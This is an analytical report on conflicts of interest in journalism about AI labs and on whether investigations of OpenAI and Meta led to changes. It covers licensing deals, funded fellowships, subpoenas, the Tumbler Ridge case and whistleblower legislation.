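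Meta, like OpenAI, buys content from publishers. Reuters agreed in 2024 to supply it with news (*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, 2026), and Condé Nast signed an AI licensing deal with it in November 2026 (White, 2026, *Condé Nast Strikes AI Licensing Deal with Meta*).

A deal with OpenAI may bring a publisher readers as well as money. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals 48% more than pages from publishers without one. If the deals cause this, a publisher that fell out with OpenAI could lose prominence in ChatGPT along with its fee. But large, well-known publishers are more likely to get deals, and ChatGPT might cite them more often anyway. BuzzStream found little connection between deals and citations.

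The fee normally goes to the publisher, so a reporter gains nothing directly by writing a kinder story. That could change at Reuters, where journalists want a share of the money their employer earns from AI companies (Shah, 2026, *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*).

### Grants to local news

OpenAI also funds journalism without buying articles. In 2023 it promised the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its own products. It later added $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. In September 2026 it gave another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports big-city newspapers, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*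 (2026). The three commitments total $15 million in cash and $13 million in credits.

OpenAI (2026) lists further support, including a training programme that has served more than 165 newsrooms abroad and 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for two American journalism schools. Tom Rubin, who runs its content partnerships, told Axios that the local news deals were part of the company's mission rather than a commercial necessity.

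Most of this money pays for software, training and engineers, and goes to newsrooms that would rarely investigate an AI lab. It could still buy goodwill, but it evidently didn't stop The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the papers in the Lenfest programme, from carrying an article in July 2026 about publishers who accused OpenAI of withholding evidence in court.

Axios is a more important case because it covers the leading labs closely. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund four new Axios local newsrooms for three years. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, called the sum "significant" but did not disclose it, and said "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" (Nieman Lab). By August 2026 OpenAI was paying to start 13 local newsletters, and in return could train its models on Axios's free articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* reports critics' objection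 that this let OpenAI choose which local news businesses succeed while improving its own reputation.

Axios had therefore received money from OpenAI when it published its investigations of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, in November 2026. However, the main article was about both companies, and three months earlier Axios had reported that OpenAI saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, so neither report looks like a favour to OpenAI.

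Good disclosure helps readers judge such cases. At the end of its article on the American Journalism Project, Axios stated that OpenAI could use part of Axios's archive, was helping to pay for the outlet's expansion and gave it AI tools. Readers learn what each side gets, but not how much money is involved. A note saying only that the two companies are "partners" would be much less useful.

### OpenAI's own talk show

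In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live technology talk show hosted by the entrepreneurs Jordi Hays and John Coogan. The reported price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

When OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN, it promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions (OpenAI, 2026). In the same announcement, it put the show under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and welcomed the hosts' help with communications and marketing outside the show. So the hosts are supposed to cover OpenAI independently while also working on its publicity. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us" (Axios' *OpenAI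 acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026)).

Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, published in December 2026, found that the show's analysis was close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hays said that where there is fear, "there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions". But the article did not compare episodes from before and after the sale, and it was just as critical of two shows that OpenAI does not own: *All-In*, a podcast by four venture capitalists, and a show from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

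The hosts were friendly with Altman long before the sale. He invested in Coogan's first company in 2013, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), an automated summary of the show. According to the same summary, the hosts used to turn down exclusives and send scoops elsewhere. The sale therefore probably deprived the public of few investigations, though it gave OpenAI a friendly platform.

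### The New York Times and its lawsuit

The New York Times has the opposite conflict of interest. It sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court to punish the company for withholding evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, is also campaigning for the news industry to resist what he calls "abuses by AI companies" (Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*).

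Stories that damage OpenAI's reputation might strengthen the Times's position in settlement talks over its lawsuit against the company. Times reporters do not run the lawsuit, but readers should know about it when they read the paper's investigations. The Times is willing to license its articles to technology companies and signed a deal with Amazon in 2025.

Readers can also check its reporting against other evidence. Ilya Sutskever's testimony, for example, confirmed its account of Helen Toner's remark about destroying the company. A conflict of interest is a good reason to look for such confirmation, but it matters much less once someone has confirmed the reporting.

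### The Tarbell dispute

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows train for three months and then spend nine months at an outlet such as Time or CBS News (Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*). The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Manifund's grants database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists almost $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. The foundation manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long supported work on AI risk.

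The dispute began with NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which a Tarbell fellow wrote. That December, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. The complaint was about who paid the reporter and did not dispute the reporting. NBC's story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and also funds Tarbell. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor on its complaint.

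NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. But the Future of Life Institute had given Tarbell only $150,000, a tiny part of its income:

$150,000 ÷ $25,993,457 ≈ 0.6%

Coefficient Giving's share is far more relevant to whether Tarbell's donors influence coverage. Tani also mentions that Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, so an article that hurts OpenAI might suit the foundation for commercial as well as ideological reasons. Coefficient Giving told Tani that it has no part in coverage decisions.

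Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He said it was telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that fellows take instructions from editors at their host newsrooms.

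A firewall can keep donors out of individual articles, but their money still affects how many reporters cover AI, and Tarbell chooses whom to train. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so it could not show that the fellowship was the reason. It also treated deepfakes, cheating and the energy used by data centres as suspicious subjects, though reporters can cover these without believing that AI might destroy humanity.

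Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a view on the subject. Semafor itself had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of that person's work.

Other funders of AI reporting have different priorities. The Pulitzer Center, which gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each, prefers stories about AI's present effects. It accuses the technology industry of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives" (Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*).

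In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend another $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR is to receive a further $250,000 (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). NPR's public editor discussed the arrangement openly (McBride (2026), in *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*).

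For their second episode, Roose and Newton interviewed two of the safety researchers OpenAI had just fired. Tarbell's donors may well have welcomed that, but the firings were major news and most programmes about AI would have wanted the same guests. The hosts wrote that they had "always resisted being doomer journalists" (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026)). Newton also runs Platformer, but its reports on the 2023 firing and the Mission Alignment team appeared before the grant.

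News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth almost ten times as much as all the money Tarbell has received. But News Corp can spend its fee on anything, while Tarbell's money pays directly for journalism about AI, so a dollar from Tarbell is more likely to affect what readers learn about the labs, for better or worse.

### Have the deals softened coverage?

Vox Media's deal with OpenAI became public a week after Vox's second article on the exit agreements. Vox Media was probably already negotiating when the articles came out, because such contracts usually take more than a week. If so, Vox published two very damaging stories despite the prospect of OpenAI's money, and OpenAI still signed the deal.

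What newsrooms did after their owners had signed is a better test, and several went on criticising OpenAI.

| Publisher | Financial tie to OpenAI | Critical articles published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vox Media | Licensing deal, May 2024 | The Verge's long report on the subpoenas to nonprofits, October 2025 |
| News Corp | Licensing deal, May 2024 | The Wall Street Journal's extract from Keach Hagey's book, March 2025; its report on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, February 2026 |
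| The Atlantic | Licensing deal, May 2024 | David Robinson's resignation essay, October 2026 |
| Condé Nast | Licensing deal, 2024 | The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, April 2026 |
| Financial Times | Licensing deal, 2024 | Its report on shorter safety testing, April 2025 |

Reuters also reported on a customer when it published Meta's internal rules for chatbots in August 2025, about ten months after it began licensing news to the company.

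These examples show that publishers with deals can keep investigating OpenAI, but they don't rule out milder effects that readers would never find out about. An editor might drop an idea before anyone starts work on it, or give a reporter three weeks instead of three months.

No study appears to have compared outlets' coverage of OpenAI before and after they signed licensing deals. Ryazanov and colleagues came closest, comparing coverage before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found that the average number of mentions per article rose by a third, but they did not look at licensing.

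A useful study would need a comparison group. Suppose that ten outlets with deals published 40 critical investigations of OpenAI in the two years before signing and 50 in the two years after. That looks reassuring until one learns that ten similar outlets without deals went from 40 to 80, because OpenAI had become a much bigger story. The outlets with deals would then have published 30 fewer than expected:

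50 − 40 × (80 ÷ 40) = −30

Even this result would have two explanations. The deals might have discouraged investigations, or publishers that were already less interested in investigating OpenAI might have been more willing to sign. Researchers could partly separate these by checking whether the two groups' coverage of OpenAI was already diverging before the deals.

### Losing access

OpenAI can also refuse to talk to a reporter. Karen Hao spent time in its offices for a profile that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. The profile described a company more secretive and competitive than its public image suggested. She says that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years.

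Hao kept reporting after she lost access because she found other sources, including many current and former employees, but the work was slower and she had to do it without the company's own explanations. The greater risk is that other reporters see what happened to her and become more cautious, though there is no documented case of a reporter softening a story about OpenAI for this reason. OpenAI also sometimes talks to reporters it doesn't expect to be kind. Altman spoke repeatedly to the New Yorker's reporters for an article that was mostly unflattering.

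In October 2026 an OpenAI publicist interrupted a filmed interview as Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair was asking Altman about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. The publicist said there were two minutes left and asked to talk about the future of AI instead, but Altman chose to answer the question (James (2026), in *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*). Vanity Fair belongs to Condé Nast, one of OpenAI's partners, but the magazine posted the clip with the interruption included.

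The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, hosts a sponsored AI podcast on which he has interviewed Altman. Some staff complained that his bookings undercut the newsroom's own attempts to get interviews, according to Tani's (2026) Semafor article, *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*. An executive who wants famous guests has a reason to stay on good terms with them. But Thompson says he has "no control" over what the magazine publishes (Long Lead's *Running on AI*), and Owens (2026), in *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era*, considers the arrangement harmless. The Atlantic published Robinson's essay on why he left OpenAI the day before the Semafor article appeared.

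### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The recipients called the subpoenas overly broad and intimidating.

One went to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had helped to compile "The OpenAI Files". On the evening of 19 August, his roommate messaged him that a man was at the door with legal papers (Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston later said that OpenAI had asked for the name of every former employee his group had spoken to, and what had been said. Reporters also rely on former employees like these.

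Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy at dinner time. He said it demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and make those companies more transparent (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. He said Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had only submitted comments on SB 53, not opposed it (The Decoder).

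Kwon's explanation accounts for part of what OpenAI asked for. Musk was suing the company and owned a competitor, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying groups that opposed its restructuring. Bank records or a list of donors could have shown this. His explanation does much less to explain a demand for messages about a state bill or the names of former employees. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to send the subpoenas and still have asked for far more than it needed.

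The subpoenas soon brought OpenAI more bad publicity, since NBC and The Verge both wrote about them at length. Calvin did stay silent for a time, but he said this was to avoid distracting from SB 53, and he spoke out once the governor had signed it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders felt uneasy about OpenAI's restructuring.

Former employees probably had more to fear, because a nonprofit that fully complied with its subpoena would have given OpenAI their names. Nobody has identified a source who withdrew or an article an editor dropped because of the subpoenas. A source who withdrew would have little reason to announce it, so the best way for a reporter to look for an effect would be to ask groups such as the Midas Project whether fewer former employees contacted them after August 2025.

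## What did the reporting actually change?

Investigations of AI labs have led companies to rewrite contracts and internal rules, sometimes within days. No chief executive has lost his job because of them, and two and a half years after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, Congress had still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers.

A change that follows an article may have had another cause, so it helps to ask in each case what changed, how soon, whether it would probably have happened anyway, and whether it lasted. The answers about cause are judgements, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the reporting.

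### The exit agreements after May 2024

OpenAI abandoned its threat to vested equity within six days of Vox's first article. Jason Kwon's team had already noticed the provision, so the company might eventually have rewritten its paperwork without Vox. But a quiet rewrite would not necessarily have released former staff who had already signed. Their release is probably the change that owes the most to the reporting.

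In June 2024, after CNBC reported that former staff feared losing access to share sales, OpenAI went further and said it would treat current and former employees alike. According to a later letter from two members of Congress, on the website of the U.S. Senate (2024), Kwon told a group of senators on 31 July that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms of *all* current and former employees, and had contacted them about it again that month. In May the company had made an exception for mutual agreements, so either it had since dropped the exception or Kwon's summary was less precise than the original message.

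In the same letter, OpenAI dates its anonymous hotline for staff to March 2024, two months before the Vox article, so the article cannot have caused it. The crisis over Altman's firing is a likelier cause, since OpenAI announced the hotline alongside the WilmerHale findings.

The change appears to have lasted. In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and almost immediately criticised it in The Atlantic. The three safety staff OpenAI had just fired also criticised it, in public letters and posts. People bound by the old agreement could hardly have done this without risking a lawsuit.

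### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Ten days later The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed her violent conversations with ChatGPT. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and banned the account without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company said her activity had not met its threshold for a referral.

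Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they might regulate the company. By 26 February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, OpenAI had promised Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, more flexible criteria for sharing account data with the authorities, a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of people who get around its safeguards. The attacker had opened a second account after the ban. In April, Altman apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry". *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

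An attack this serious would probably have led to some change without the Journal. OpenAI had contacted the police after the shooting, so investigators would have known about the account. But the provincial government would very likely not have learned about the debate among OpenAI's staff within ten days, because seven months later it still did not have the attacker's chat records. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said in September that the company had refused to provide them. Without the Journal's sources, OpenAI could have presented its decision as the routine application of a threshold.

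It is less clear whether the reporting changed the threshold itself. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, said the company would have reported the account under its new rules, according to The Decoder. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) describes the new rules as changes OpenAI had already made. If the company loosened its criteria before 20 February, the Journal's story cannot have caused that change, though it could still explain the police hotline and the further promises.

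Lawyers have also used the story. Victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman when Global News published *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. Its complaint cites the Journal's reporting and whistleblowers for its account of what OpenAI's staff recommended, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province seeks damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order would be legally binding, unlike OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister.

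No court has tested these allegations. The province's most serious claim, that leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police, comes partly from the newspaper, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Sharma answered that OpenAI made the decision not to call the police in the United States.

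The two sides also disagree about whether the promised changes have happened. Sharma said OpenAI had not taken meaningful steps to address the community's concerns. Tech Times UK presented her allegation as fact in its subheading, saying the reforms "were never delivered". OpenAI says it is continuing its safety work. The number of accounts it referred to Canadian police before and after February 2026 would be better evidence than either side's statement.

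Even an honest promise could be hard to keep, because a looser threshold would expose more harmless users to the police. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers find 1,000 alarming accounts in a year, and two belong to people who will attack someone. Referring only the 50 most specific threats might catch one of the two. Referring all 1,000 would catch both, but would also send the police the private conversations of 998 people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI might then face privacy complaints and pressure to raise the threshold again.

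### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. One rule allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

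The main change came before the article was published. After Reuters sent its questions earlier that month, Meta confirmed that the document was real and deleted the passages about romantic conversations with children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the article was published. Two weeks after publication, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers.

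An earlier investigation gives some idea of what Meta would have done without this one. In April 2025 Horwitz, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported after months of testing that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users who said they were children. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured, though it also blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main chatbot. The written permission for romantic conversations stayed in the document for another four months, until Reuters asked about it. Meta could not dismiss its own rules the way it had dismissed the Journal's tests.

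Meta told Reuters that it had not revised some other passages the reporters had asked about, and it declined to share the new version of the document, so outsiders can't check whether it later restored or reworded anything. In January 2026 Meta took a much bigger step and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether. But a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms was days away, and that may explain the timing better than the five-month-old Reuters article.

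### Altman after the New Yorker article

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on far more documents than Vox's first article about the exit agreements, but it produced no visible change in OpenAI's leadership. Altman was still chief executive in late November. Two months after the article appeared, OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public.

Some of the reasons are specific to OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman in 2023 for much the same behaviour, and within days more than 700 employees threatened to leave. Any later director who read the article would have known how that attempt ended. Many of the episodes were several years old, and Altman disputed some of the others. He also told the reporters that he had changed, and memos from 2023 could not show whether he had.

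The article may have had effects that are hard to see. A director might have privately asked for closer supervision of Altman, or an investor might have privately insisted on a particular clause in a contract. The article also published long extracts from internal papers weeks before the Musk trial began, though Musk's lawyers already knew about Sutskever's memo and had questioned him about it the previous October.

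Readers, employees and future shareholders learned from the investigation how Altman's colleagues had described him in writing. He kept his job, which doesn't make the investigation a failure, because reporters don't set out to get a chief executive fired. But the case gives little reason to expect publication to remove a powerful executive.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

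On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The whistleblowers had recently filed a formal complaint about the company's agreements with its staff. SEC rule 21F-17(a) forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

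Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), from a site that campaigns for whistleblowers, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to the federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep agreements secret even if the agreements themselves broke securities law.
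- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report violations.

The lawyer asked the SEC to fine companies for such agreements even if they had already corrected them, so OpenAI's reversal in May would not have ended the matter. No result is publicly known. The SEC doesn't normally announce its investigations, so we can't tell from its silence whether it has an open case or never pursued the complaint. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, its prospectus will have to describe any material legal proceedings, which could reveal a large case.

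The complaint reached Congress, and documents show much of how it got there. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked to disclose information to the federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. Nine of the letter's ten footnotes cite press reports; eight of those cite The Washington Post, and none cites Vox (Grassley, 2024).

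The Post seems to have learned of the complaint from Congress, rather than alerting the senator to it. It obtained the complaint and the letter to Gensler from a congressional source, according to Whistleblower Network News. Whistleblowers had also given the letter to Grassley's office themselves, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Post's article then gave Grassley something to cite. The only footnote without a press report lists Grassley's own letters and statements about agreements that silence whistleblowers, which go back to 2014, a decade before anyone reported on OpenAI's contracts.

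The Post's other article, which described how OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, is better evidence of influence. Grassley relied on it for his whole account of that episode, including details from its interviews with employees that he does not attribute to any other source.

A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent Altman a longer list of questions, in the letter that relays Kwon's promise. They drew directly on Piper's reporting, citing Vox for the lifelong ban on criticism. They also cited several newspapers for Altman's investments and the testing of GPT-4 in India.

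But the two lawmakers also cited the Reuters story about Q* to support a claim that the board had fired Altman partly over "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". Five months earlier, OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review had ruled out concerns about safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing. A footnote in an official letter doesn't show that lawmakers checked the article, and weak reporting can influence Congress as easily as strong reporting.

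### The federal whistleblower bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, just under a year after the first Vox article. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five other senators from both parties as cosponsors, including Brian Schatz, who had written to OpenAI about its agreements in July 2024. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, justifies the bill by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. Vox had made OpenAI's agreements public, so its reporting supplied at least part of the case for the bill.

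The bill would fill the gap that the "right to warn" signatories complained about. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign for such laws, point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used this wording for government employees for decades, so courts already have experience with it. They also say the proposals still have gaps.

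Under the bill, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the bill might not have helped the safety staff whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Reporters would benefit mainly indirectly, if more employees complained to Congress and the complaints later became public.

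The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports it, called it "active but stalled in committee" in January 2026, and LegisLetter had recorded no further action by June.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The amendment also covered contractors. The watchdog group POGO reported in September that the House had passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but that the Senate had failed to bring its own version to the floor in a vote of 50 to 46. Senators had therefore apparently not voted on the amendment, though negotiators from the two chambers could still add it to the final text. They seem to have been working on the bill in mid-November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on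 military technology (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

Trahan's second proposal is a broad draft law on AI, which she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published in June 2026. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The draft is contentious because it would override state laws for three years, a provision named in the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan, who co-wrote the 2024 letter, had thus tied whistleblower protection to a much harder political question.

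The bill might well exist without Vox's reporting. The thirteen employees who signed the "right to warn" letter asked for similar protections, and Grassley had a long record on the subject. Two of the signatories had left OpenAI before the article and refused or resented the company's terms, so they had their own reasons to speak. The reporting probably made the problem easier to explain to other senators, because it gave them a contract to read instead of a general worry about secrecy.

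### California's SB 53

California acted sooner, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53 in September 2025, sixteen months after the Vox article. The law took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

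The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Sayidali and colleagues object to the high threshold for safety warnings, which must concern a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

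The Tumbler Ridge attack shows how high that bar is. Canadian police said that the attacker killed eight people and injured about 25:

8 + 25 = 33

Even if every injury in the attack was serious, an employee who had predicted it exactly would have been warning about a danger below California's threshold. The federal bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard could plausibly cover such a warning. Neither measure would protect an employee who went to The Wall Street Journal instead of the authorities.

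SB 53 is harder to connect to the press than Grassley's bill, because no footnoted letter links it to the reporting. California's legislature had already passed whistleblower protections in August 2024, as part of a broader AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed. Lawmakers had introduced that bill in February 2024, before Vox published anything about the exit agreements, so the state would probably have considered AI legislation anyway. The reporting may have helped the whistleblower provisions survive when lawmakers wrote SB 53, a more modest bill, the following year.

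### Inquiries that followed incidents

Most of the state and federal inquiries into OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 followed incidents that the victims, the company or a government made public, such as the break-ins by AI agents. Lawmakers would have had reason to ask about these events even if no newspaper had investigated them, so the inquiries shouldn't count as results of investigative journalism.

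Reuters's September story about the German wiki falls between the two groups. OpenAI admitted the episode a day later, so the story probably determined the timing. But OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face, so it would likely have adopted some kind of disclosure policy anyway.

### What happens in other industries?

Counting the companies that changed after bad publicity can give a very misleading picture, because editors may choose stories that were likely to end well anyway. Suppose that there are 100 bad practices, of which 50 are cheap to fix and 50 are expensive. Left alone, companies would fix 60% of the cheap ones and 10% of the expensive ones. Newspapers write about 40 cheap ones and 10 expensive ones, and their articles have no effect at all. The share that companies fix would be:

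Covered: (0.60 × 40 + 0.10 × 10) ÷ 50 = 25 ÷ 50 = 50%

Not covered: (0.60 × 10 + 0.10 × 40) ÷ 50 = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

Press coverage would seem to have more than doubled the rate of reform, although in this example it achieved nothing.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales reduced this problem in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2008), a study of Russian companies that mistreated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. An investment fund, Hermitage, lobbied Western newspapers to write about such abuses, and it had the most reason to do so when it owned shares in the company. The economists therefore used the fund's holdings at the start of the period to predict which abuses the newspapers would cover. Those holdings should have had little to do with how easy a later abuse was to reverse.

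A study of Russian companies found that coverage in the British and American press made companies more likely to reverse an abuse. The coverage seemed to work partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act. Both effects appear in the AI cases. OpenAI needs researchers who believe it will treat them fairly, so a story about vested equity threatened its reputation with the people it was trying to hire. After the Tumbler Ridge report, Canadian ministers could threaten regulation.

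Research on executive pay is less encouraging. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) examined more than 11,000 articles about the pay of American chief executives from 1994 to 2002. Journalists were fairly good at identifying executives who earned more than their companies' size and performance would justify, but there was little evidence that companies responded to negative coverage by cutting the excess pay or replacing the chief executive. Altman similarly kept his job after the New Yorker article.

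*Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* (Kuhnen and Niessen, 2012) helps reconcile the two results. Stock options were the most criticised part of executives' pay during the years studied. After more negative coverage, companies granted fewer options but raised less controversial kinds of pay, such as salary, and total pay did not change. A company may therefore correct what the press criticised and leave the larger arrangement in place.

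OpenAI's treatment of its staff may be an example of substitution. It dropped the clause that banned criticism, but its confidentiality rules still limit what employees can reveal, and in October 2026 it dismissed three people for allegedly breaking them. Every company needs some confidentiality rules, so this is weaker evidence than the figures on pay.

None of this research applies directly to AI labs. Hermitage could profit if a Russian company reversed an abuse, while most sources at AI labs have no such stake. The American companies studied were publicly traded, and their shareholders could vote against directors, which OpenAI's investors could not do during most of the reporting on it.

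### Which practices changed most readily?

Labs changed narrow, easy-to-correct practices more readily than they changed their leaders or their spending on safety. OpenAI could remove a paragraph from a contract, and Meta could delete a rule. OpenAI could also set up a phone line to the Canadian police without delaying a product.

Reports about problems that were more expensive to fix had less effect. The Washington Post's July 2024 report on GPT-4o's hurried safety tests does not seem to have led to longer ones, since some testers had even less time for o3 nine months later. Fortune reported that the Superalignment team hadn't received computing power it was supposed to get, but OpenAI had already dissolved the team, so this case is weak evidence of what reporting can change.

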